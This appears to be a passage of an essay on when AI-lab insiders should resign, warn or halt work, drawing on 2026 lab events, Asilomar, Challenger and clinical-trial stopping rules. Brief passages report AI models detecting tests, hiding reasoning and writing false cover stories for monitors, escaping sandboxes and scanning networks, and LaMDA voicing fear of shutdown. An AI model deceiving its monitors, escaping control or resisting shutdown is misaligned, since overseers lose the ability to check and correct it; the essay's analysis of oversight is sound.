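A resignation can be more persuasive than a complaint because it is a costly signal, a sacrifice that sincere people are much more willing to make than insincere ones. Suppose 200 researchers are tempted to publish a warning, but only 100 of them believe it. If they lose nothing by publishing, all 200 do it, and a reader has a 50% chance of hearing from a believer. If they must give up a large block of shares, perhaps only 25 believers and two of the others publish, and the chance rises to 25 in 27, or about 93%. These numbers are invented, but the effect doesn't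 depend on the exact values. The sacrifice is evidence that the researchers mean what they say, though they may still be wrong.

The main argument against resigning is that each careful person who leaves makes the next alarm less likely. Suppose ten people at a lab would recognise a danger, and each has a 20% chance of raising the alarm. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. It falls to 67% if five resign and to 36% if eight do. In the threshold model, the people who leave may also be the ones who would have acted first and prompted others to follow.

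This calculation assumes that people decide independently and that the lab replaces them with less careful staff. It also counts alarms raised, whether or not anyone responds. Staying is worth much less at a lab whose executives dismiss warnings, as OpenAI's reportedly did with the two employees who questioned its monitoring.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had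 to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as responsible.

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, before his equity began to vest at six. Replying to sceptics who think lab staff talk about catastrophe to make their products seem powerful, he told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing at close to $2 trillion, so even a small grant of shares might have been worth a lot, but the value of Coxon's is not public. He kept his equity in OpenAI, so he still had a financial interest in the industry.

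The sacrifice didn't stop people from questioning his motives. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that within days Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested the resignation was "orchestrated".

Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both risked their jobs by confirming an attack on their own employer. They also showed that, at Anthropic at least, employees could say such things without resigning first.

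Coxon offered little specific evidence. He pointed to the summer's hacking incidents, which were already public, and described models that detect when someone is testing them as "just a daily fact" of the work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) summarises a WIRED interview in which he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" of the two and said it wasn't currently cutting corners.

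That seems to conflict with his claim that neither company was acting responsibly, but the two statements are consistent if he considers the race itself irresponsible, however carefully a company runs it. He feared that a lab under pressure to race would eventually skip steps. Outsiders can't check a prediction like this the way they could check the exit agreements that Kelsey Piper published in 2024, and no manager could have fixed the problem in a weekend.

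Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon never told the public what to do about the danger. This is a fair criticism of the post as advice to ordinary readers, but Coxon did ask other lab researchers to "call for different conditions". He also suggested to WIRED that OpenAI and Anthropic start by jointly restricting recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

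Senator Bernie Sanders, who already favoured regulation, responded to the resignation the next day by promising a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the post, the leaders of the biggest labs called for a slowdown. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a similar warning two days before him. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

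### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the joint letter that lab employees published on 28 July 2026, was much more cautious than Coxon's post. It asked the US government to back an international effort to build "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories said that AI might soon do AI research by itself, and that every company and country faced intense pressure not to slow down alone.

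The letter didn't ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did want the option of one later.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* reports the first day's signature count. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The signatories included Dario Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, Pachocki and Mark Chen from OpenAI, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind.

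Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some signatories of "Right to Warn" had hidden their names in 2024, but this time staff were agreeing with their bosses. They risked very little by signing, so the letter was weak evidence of how strongly they held its views.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate, meaning that everyone knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. This matters in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the labs might be safer if they slowed down together but each fears being the only one to do so. Knowing that rivals share the worry makes it easier to propose a deal, though labs would still be tempted to break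 it.

Executives who signed the letter could also keep opposing specific rules. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Supporting one of those bills would have required a greater sacrifice than signing the letter, so it would have been stronger evidence of commitment.

### What followed the letter

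On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

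The government refused to help. On the day of Coxon's resignation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Two days after Amodei's essay, Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and argued that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Congress was divided and inactive (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

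The administration was willing to restrict individual products, but not to set a general pace for the industry. Earlier in the summer it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and had delayed an OpenAI release.

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back a product even when each may do so alone. The plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down by itself, and that labs may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

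Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs will still have to show that four executives' public praise for the same idea amounts to an agreement.

The table separates events that merely followed the letter from those it may have caused.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Link to the letter |
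|---|---|---|
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack | None: the letter came out three days later |
| Late July to August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Possible, but Altman said the attack had forced the pause |
| 12 September | Leaders of four labs endorse a slower pace | Possible: Amodei had signed the letter, but his essay cited the attack and AI's growing ability to build AI |
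| 18 September | Subscribers sue the labs | Direct: the complaint uses the letter as evidence |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces another pause | Unlikely: an agent had escaped five days earlier |

Given the dates, the letter could have influenced the labs' summer pauses, but the incidents are a simpler explanation. On 4 June, before either the letter or the attack, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, so the idea didn't start with the signatories.

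The lawsuit has the clearest link to the letter. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the complaint traces the alleged coordination back to July and quotes the letter's phrase "intense competitive pressure". The signatories had cited that pressure as a reason for the government to intervene.

Labs that take the letter's argument seriously believe they can't slow down alone, but they risk a lawsuit if they agree to slow down together, and the government won't organise a slowdown for them. OpenAI paused by itself in both the summer and September, so a lab can make a short halt alone. The belief that labs can't slow down alone is more convincing for long halts. On 28 August, a month after its chief scientist signed the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. It had said ten days earlier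 that its largest planned run was on hold, and it is unclear whether the new run was the one on hold.

The labs were still asking for help in December, when *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called on the same day for strict limits. By then, their requests had annoyed many of the people they needed to persuade. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) had reported that lawmakers and White House officials were coming to see AI leaders as a political liability.

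### The debates of November 2026

Much of the argument inside the labs never becomes a letter. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies and reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

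Staff disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem. One proposal was to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only inside the company, perhaps while selling products based on the models' work. Others wanted to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that the executives would put profit first.

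OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered the proposal more directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Anthropic is right about internal use, since the Hugging Face attack came largely from a model never meant for release. Keeping models internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it wouldn't stop a model from escaping, and it would give outsiders fewer chances to notice the model's faults. Of the options under debate, only halting training would prevent new models of this kind.

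Unlike Coxon, these employees described how unreleased models behave in tests. They could do so because they or their contacts were still close to the work, which supports the case for staying. But they spoke anonymously, so readers can't judge what each person had seen, and "many employees" could mean dozens or hundreds.

The threat of a mass walkout helped to bring Altman back in 2023, but none of the safety protests at the labs has yet used one. A similar threat to quit unless the lab stopped a particular training run would avoid much of the case against resigning, because careful people would leave only if the lab refused. Signing would also show that staff were serious, since they would then have to quit or lose their credibility. It would be harder to find enough people to sign, because staff in 2023 had a job offer from Microsoft and were defending the value of their shares, which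 a halt to training would probably reduce.

### A collective halt that held

In 1974, biologists jointly halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which they had recently learned to make by joining genetic material from different species and growing it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

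In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in Science, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped invent the technique, signed. Unlike the lab employees of 2026, the signatories were pausing their own work, which made their warning more believable. Berg later wrote that scientists universally observed the halt.

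The letter also proposed an international meeting early the next year. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the halt with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. For riskier work, researchers would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines, and institutions that broke them could lose their funding.

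| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | A small field whose leaders mostly knew one another | A few US companies, plus competitors in China |
| What would stop | Two kinds of experiment | "Automated AI development", which the letter left undefined |
| Who could enforce it | A public funder | Nobody at present: private investors pay, and the government rejects general limits |
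| How work would resume | A meeting within months, then graded safety rules | No date or condition |

The feared accidents never happened, and NIH relaxed its rules within a few years. The halt may therefore have been a false alarm, although the precautions could have prevented some harm. The halt did well on the other measures of success, since the risky work stopped, most researchers accepted the decision, and an NIH committee continued to review experiments afterwards.

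The small size of the field is probably the least important difference, since only a handful of companies train frontier models and four of their leaders endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Incentives matter more. A biologist who broke the halt would have struggled to benefit, because academic careers depend on publishing and publication would have revealed the breach, but a company can profit from a model without disclosing how it was made.

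Competition also put pressure on the biologists' rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that NIH had not yet approved. The team destroyed the material and started again with an approved version. The team depended on NIH, and no American agency has similar power over AI labs.

Labs could copy some of the biologists' approach without waiting for the US government. Their employees could ask for a halt to one clearly defined kind of training run, such as one in which AI agents design their successor with little human supervision, and name a date for agreeing on the conditions for restarting. A halt this narrow would be easier to check and would leave most of the business running. Addressing the request to each lab separately might also carry less antitrust risk than an agreement among chief executives.

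Berg doubted that scientists could repeat Asilomar in an industry. In a 2008 Nature article, he argued that publicly funded researchers should agree on rules with the wider public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can at least stop for a few weeks by itself, but competing labs have not yet tried to stop together.

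## How strong the evidence must be

Insiders usually have to decide whether to act before anyone knows if the danger is real. How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do, because a mistaken two-day pause does much less damage than a mistaken firing.

### A simple decision rule

A short calculation makes this more exact. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, because nobody at a lab could measure these quantities precisely. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *L* the harm that a halt would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

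*pL* > *C*

If *p* is 0.3, *L* is 100 and *C* is 5, the expected benefit is 30, six times the cost.

This version assumes that the halt will last. Let *r* be the chance that someone reverses it, and *V* the value of being able to intervene again later. A reversed halt prevents no harm in this model, still incurs the cost of acting, and destroys the ability to intervene again, much as most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats in 2023. The condition becomes

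*p*(1 − *r*)*L* > *C* + *rV*

With *V* at 40 and the other numbers unchanged, the decision depends on the chance of reversal.

| Chance of reversal | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 | 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 13 | Act |
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9 | 5 + 0.7 × 40 = 33 | Don't act |

When the chance of reversal is 0.7, even certainty about the danger wouldn't justify acting, because the benefit would rise only to 30. In practice, though, better evidence of the danger should also make a reversal less likely.

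Rearranging the condition gives the lowest *p* that justifies an action: (*C* + *rV*) / ((1 − *r*)*L*). Suppose a short pause has a *C* of 1 and a 5% chance of reversal, and that it prevents only 50 units of harm because it just gives people time to look for the fault. A dismissal has a *C* of 20 and a 50% chance of reversal, and it prevents 100 units. With *V* still 40, the pause is worthwhile if the danger is more than about 6% likely. The dismissal requires a likelihood of 80%, so a short, reversible pause needs much less proof.

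Enormous stakes don't excuse weak evidence when a reversal is likely, unless the insiders believe this is their last chance to act. Some AI researchers fear human extinction, so *L* may be unknown or unlimited. If *L* is a million and *V* stays at 40, even the action with a 70% chance of reversal is worthwhile when *p* is about one in 9,000, and insiders would have to stop almost everything on a hunch. But if later dangers could be just as bad, the ability to stop them is also extremely valuable. Suppose *V* is always 40% of *L*, and both are so large that *C* hardly matters. The required *p* is then 0.4*r*/(1 − *r*), which is 10% when *r* is 0.2 and 93% when *r* is 0.7. If the insiders believe they won't get another chance, *V* is zero, and a very small *p* is enough.

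Insiders also estimate *p* badly. A researcher who puts a danger at 30% may have no better grounds for that number than for 10% or 60%. This uncertainty could change the decision in the first row of the table, where the break-even point is about 16%. The short pause is worthwhile at both 10% and 60%, which is a good reason to start with it.

### When many people can act alone

Even if each person rarely makes a mistake, a large group will contain someone who does. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any member of a group can act without the others' agreement, the group will act too often, even if every member wants only the common good. This happens because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the benefit. Likewise, if any member can block something, as with a right to stop work, the group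 will block too often.

If each of 100 people has an independent 1% chance of raising a mistaken alarm, the chance of at least one mistaken alarm is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 1,000 people, a mistaken alarm is almost certain.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people correct for this by imagining that they are the most convinced member of the group and asking whether the action would still look worthwhile. In one of their examples, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If four people can act, each should require an estimate one standard deviation above zero. An insider at a lab can do something similar by asking why colleagues who seem to have the same evidence haven't acted. Sometimes they haven't seen it, as with the OpenAI leaders who didn't know about the agents' message board.

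Voting is another remedy. Suppose a panel of five must decide by majority whether to halt a run, and each member has an independent 5% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there. The chance that at least three make this mistake is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.1%. If any one member could order the halt, the chance of a false alarm would be 23%.

However, a majority rule can miss real dangers. If each of five members independently has a 40% chance of recognising a danger, a majority will recognise it 32% of the time and at least one member will 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to let one person order a short pause and to require a majority for anything drastic.

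The 0.1% figure also depends on the members making mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same test, and it wrongly signals danger 2% of the time, the panel will raise a false alarm at least 2% of the time, however many members it has. Silence causes the opposite error, a missed emergency. A member who has doubts but says nothing is in effect voting to carry on, so a divided panel can look unanimous.

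The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the case for restraint, arguing that the historical record supports those who acted without permission. Bostrom and colleagues take this argument seriously and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War, even though most people with access would presumably have voted against the leak. But they reply that successful rebels may simply be more memorable, and that other pressures may have kept people too obedient in the past.

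People who report dangers at AI labs still risk their jobs, so far fewer mistaken alarms will lead to action than the 63% figure suggests. The case for restraint is strongest for acts that nobody can undo, such as publishing instructions for a weapon, and much weaker for a pause.

### The Challenger teleconference

On 27 January 1986, the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol had good evidence of danger but could not prove it. The company built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. If hot gas got past both rings, it could burn through the booster. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch. Thiokol had calculated that the rings were at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight.

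Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, describe what the engineers knew. Their evidence was mixed.

| Evidence | Ring temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight in January 1985 | 53°F | Gas passed the first ring at two joints and left jet-black grease |
| Flight in October 1985 | 75°F | Gas passed the first ring but left a smaller, lighter stain |
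| Laboratory test of how quickly a squeezed ring springs back | 100°F, 75°F and 50°F | The ring kept contact at 100°F, but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for over 10 minutes at 50°F |
| Four test firings on the ground | 47–50°F | The rings held |

At about 8:45 p.m. Florida time, Thiokol and NASA staff at three sites began a teleconference, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed from testimony. Boisjoly explained that cold rings would be harder and would seal more slowly. He told the Commission that sealing with them was like pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. When someone asked him to quantify the risk, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying to get more data since October. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F.

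George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reportedly asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy later said he had objected to a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, because the limit could also delay later flights.

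Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Thompson sketched the joint for them again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. Both gave up when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. One of them, Joe Kilminster, told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol now recommended launching. NASA's Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

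Engineers normally had to show that the shuttle was ready to fly before a launch, but Boisjoly testified that this time they had to prove it was not. Lund felt the same pressure, but recognised the reversal only days later. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the Commission. Another Thiokol participant, Brian Russell, thought the discussion was much like an ordinary readiness review. But Robison and colleagues argue that evidence of increased risk should have been enough to make NASA pause, whoever had the burden of proof.

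Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. According to *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), which discusses his memoir, he refused to sign the launch recommendation, so Kilminster signed it. McDonald pointed out that the boosters were supposedly qualified only for temperatures between 40°F and 90°F. Mulloy replied that the lower limit applied to the average fuel temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald's argument was promising because he could show a broken rule without proving that the rings would fail. Similarly, lab staff in California can report a violation more easily than a catastrophic danger.

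The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute. Mulloy and Reinartz spoke to Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, late that night about the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

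By the decision rule, the engineers had more than enough evidence for a delay. NASA had already postponed the launch that day because of crosswinds, and Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. If losing the shuttle and its crew was even 1,000 times worse than losing a day, any chance of disaster above 0.1% justified waiting. A permanent 53°F limit would have meant a much larger loss, and Mulloy was thinking of that limit. If Thiokol had asked only for a delay and left the permanent limit for later, NASA might have found it harder to refuse.

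### Misconduct or mistake?

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer". McDonald's memoir supports this conclusion. He wrote that NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed a large contract, and that the two together could have cost Thiokol more than $1 billion.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to find misconduct, but changed her mind after studying the records. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she blames a process she calls the normalization of deviance. Over several years, engineers and managers found damage to the boosters, analysed each case and officially accepted the risk. Because the damage grew gradually and most flights had none, each decision seemed reasonable. On the eve of the launch, people followed their usual procedures, which required quantitative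 evidence. Vaughan thinks that standard suited a decision to launch, but that the experts' observations and intuition should have counted as reasons not to launch.

Vaughan also explains the silence at the end of the call. Some people deferred to authority, and others thought they hadn't worked on the boosters recently enough to comment. Because Thiokol had muted its line during the private discussion, NASA staff didn't know that the engineers still objected. The engineers didn't know that people at the other sites expected NASA to cancel the launch. One engineer feared a catastrophe but did not speak on the call. The others expected further damage but not a catastrophe.

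Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of this persuasive but objected that Vaughan relied too heavily on people having followed the rules, which "tends to assume what needs to be proven". Meiksins also thought Vaughan had seen relatively little of what happened inside Thiokol. This is a good objection, because managers can follow every procedure and still give a customer the answer it wants. Vaughan's account better explains why NASA had tolerated O-ring damage for years, while commercial pressure better explains why Thiokol changed its recommendation in half an hour. However, Mason testified that the managers had also considered tests in which badly cut rings still sealed.

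Writers also disagree about whether the engineers could have made a stronger case. After the disaster, two of the Commission's investigators compared temperature and damage across all the launches and found a clear relationship. Vaughan believes the engineers had the data to do this themselves. Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data, argued that a simple chart would have stopped the launch. Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers had asked for the launch temperatures and never received them. They add that Tufte's chart showed damage to the rings, while the engineers feared that cold rings might not seal at all. Boisjoly, who co-wrote the reply, had an obvious interest in defending his own work, but if this account is right, NASA demanded proof from people who lacked the data to provide it.

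### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

A warning at Google in 2022 got much less support from experts. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer, was testing LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, for discriminatory and hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient, meaning it could have feelings. In April he sent executives a document with conversations in which LaMDA described its emotions and a fear of being turned off. Google's reviewers told him the evidence didn't support his claim.

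Lemoine took the matter outside the company, and in June Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. The Washington Post reported that before he lost access to his account, he emailed about 200 colleagues to say LaMDA was sentient, and that nobody replied. Google dismissed him in July.

Lemoine's conversations with LaMDA were real, but they were poor evidence that it was sentient. LaMDA had learned from a huge amount of human writing, so it could produce a convincing description of fear whether or not it felt any. Lemoine also asked leading questions, at one point telling LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. He could have tested whether his questions were shaping the answers by asking equally leading questions that assumed it was not sentient.

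Boisjoly's fellow engineers shared his concern, and he was predicting a physical failure that they could investigate. Few of the experts who considered Lemoine's claim accepted it, and he offered no test that might have changed their minds. This lack of support doesn't prove that Lemoine was wrong, since Boisjoly also failed to persuade the people in charge, and scientists have no agreed test for sentience.

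### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

The decision rule counts damage to later interventions only when someone reverses a halt. An unnecessary halt that lasts could also do harm if it makes people take the next warning less seriously. Suppose such a halt destroys a tenth of *V*. In the example with a 20% chance of reversal, this adds 0.7 × 0.8 × 4, or about 2, to the expected harm, raising it from 13 to 15, still well below the benefit of 24.

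US tornado warnings offer some evidence on whether this effect is real, because for years roughly three in four were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter, compares casualties in parts of the country with different false-alarm rates, using data from 1986 onwards. Simmons later said that a tornado was more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average rate, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. He also said that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. This reduced false alarms, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take shelter.

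In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reported a different result for the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether residents took protective action, and residents had little idea what the rate was. Residents who believed the rate was higher were more likely to take shelter.

Both studies could be right, because one measured deaths and the other measured how people say they respond to warnings. Deaths also depend on housing and on how quickly people react, and people may not act in an emergency the way they say they do. Together, the studies give moderate support to the idea that false alarms weaken later responses, but the effect isn't inevitable.

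Repeated false alarms from one employee may reduce trust in later warnings more at a lab than elsewhere, because colleagues will remember who raised them. The effect could also be smaller, since colleagues can investigate an alert and see why it was reasonable. Virginia Mason's patient safety alerts suggest that people can tolerate frequent alarms when each one causes little disruption and someone investigates it.

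### Matching the action to the evidence

The scale below is a rule of thumb, not an established standard. The example is a model's suspected escape from its sandbox. Each stronger kind of evidence removes a source of error, so it can justify an action that is more disruptive or harder to undo.

| Best evidence so far | Example | Strongest action it usually supports |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand report | A colleague describes the escape | Ask for the logs, preserve records and alert someone who can check |
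| First-hand record | The insider has logs showing the model on the internet | Pause that run for hours or days, and report to the board or a regulator |
| Reproduced test | A second team repeats the escape under controlled conditions | Halt all work on the model until tests show that the fault is gone |
| Independent confirmation | Outside evaluators with their own access find the same fault | Halt work for months, or remove a leader who refuses to act |

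On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders had first-hand records of agents scanning the company's network, which would have justified pausing a single test. Sutskever's 2023 memo relied heavily on second-hand claims, so by this scale it supported an inquiry but not yet a dismissal. An accusation of dishonesty can't be checked by repeating an experiment, but several people can separately describe the same conduct and provide their own records of it.

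The evidence also has to support the specific claim being made. Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, and his evidence was first-hand records of what it wrote. Repeating the conversations a hundred times would have shown only that it wrote such things reliably.

An insider may need to act on weaker evidence when the harm would occur before anyone could get better evidence. Thiokol's engineers had no time to run new tests the night before the Challenger launch, but a delay would have been easy to undo. Someone considering a drastic step should first consider whether a short pause would give them time to check.

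Managers could misuse the scale by demanding independent confirmation while denying outsiders the access they need to provide it. An insider in that situation can reasonably take the first-hand records to a regulator, which may be able to demand the rest of the evidence.

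## Deciding in advance what triggers a stop

The night before Challenger's launch, the Thiokol engineers who opposed it were asking for a new temperature limit. If that limit had been in the launch rules for years, they would only have had to show that the O-rings were too cold.

The argument for pre-commitment generalises from cases like this:

1. In a crisis, money and loyalty distort people's judgement.
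2. People who agree on a rule earlier don't know whose project it will stop, so they have less reason to bend it.
3. A stop under that rule therefore looks less like a power struggle, and those affected are more likely to accept it.

Commercial pressure probably distorted Thiokol's decision, but people in a crisis also know things that whoever wrote the rules beforehand could not. Anyone setting a threshold in 2023 had to guess what a dangerous model would look like three years later. OpenAI's missed alarm of 27 June 2026 also suggests that bad decisions can have causes other than bias.

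The claim that the people writing the rule are impartial is the weakest. A frontier lab has one main business, so executives who write a rule for halting training know that it will halt their own training. They can also rewrite the rule, which California's SB 53 allows if the lab publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A promise to stop is therefore credible only if breaking or amending it would hurt the lab more than stopping would.

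A rule may also just shift the argument from whether to stop to whether the model has crossed the threshold. That is still an improvement, because evidence can sometimes settle the narrower question. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had a rule about who could dismiss Altman but none about what conduct would lead to dismissal, so their opponents could easily suspect other motives.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

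Medicine has used such rules for decades. In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is getting the drug and who a placebo, but a data monitoring board does. Its members are typically a few specialists in the disease, a statistician and sometimes an ethicist, none of whom works for the drug's maker or treats patients in the trial. A separate statistician sends them the results for each group at intervals. The company doesn't see these results, so it can't use a narrow lead for its drug as a reason to ask for more time. The board recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor or the trial's steering committee makes the final decision.

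The board needs a stopping boundary because repeated checking makes false alarms more likely. Researchers commonly accept a result if *p* is below 0.05, where *p* is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. A board that applied this test at five evenly spaced points in each trial would wrongly find a difference in about 14% of trials of a useless drug.

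Two common boundaries keep the overall error near 5%. The Haybittle-Peto rule requires very strong evidence at every early check. The O'Brien-Fleming rule starts even stricter and relaxes as data accumulate. With five checks, the trial stops at check *k* if the difference between the groups, divided by its standard error, exceeds 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

| Check | Share of data collected | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if *p* is below | Haybittle-Peto: stop if *p* is below |
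|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.000005 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.0013 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.023 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.041 | about 0.05 |

In the Women's Health Initiative, a US study of hormone therapy after menopause, investigators used O'Brien-Fleming boundaries but required less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit. They gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either oestrogen with progestin or a placebo, and planned to follow them for eight and a half years. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, the board recommended stopping. The breast cancer results had crossed their boundary for harm, and an index combining the main outcomes also suggested that the risks outweighed the benefits. For every 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year, the investigators estimated eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer, eight extra strokes and seven extra coronary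 events, but five fewer hip fractures.

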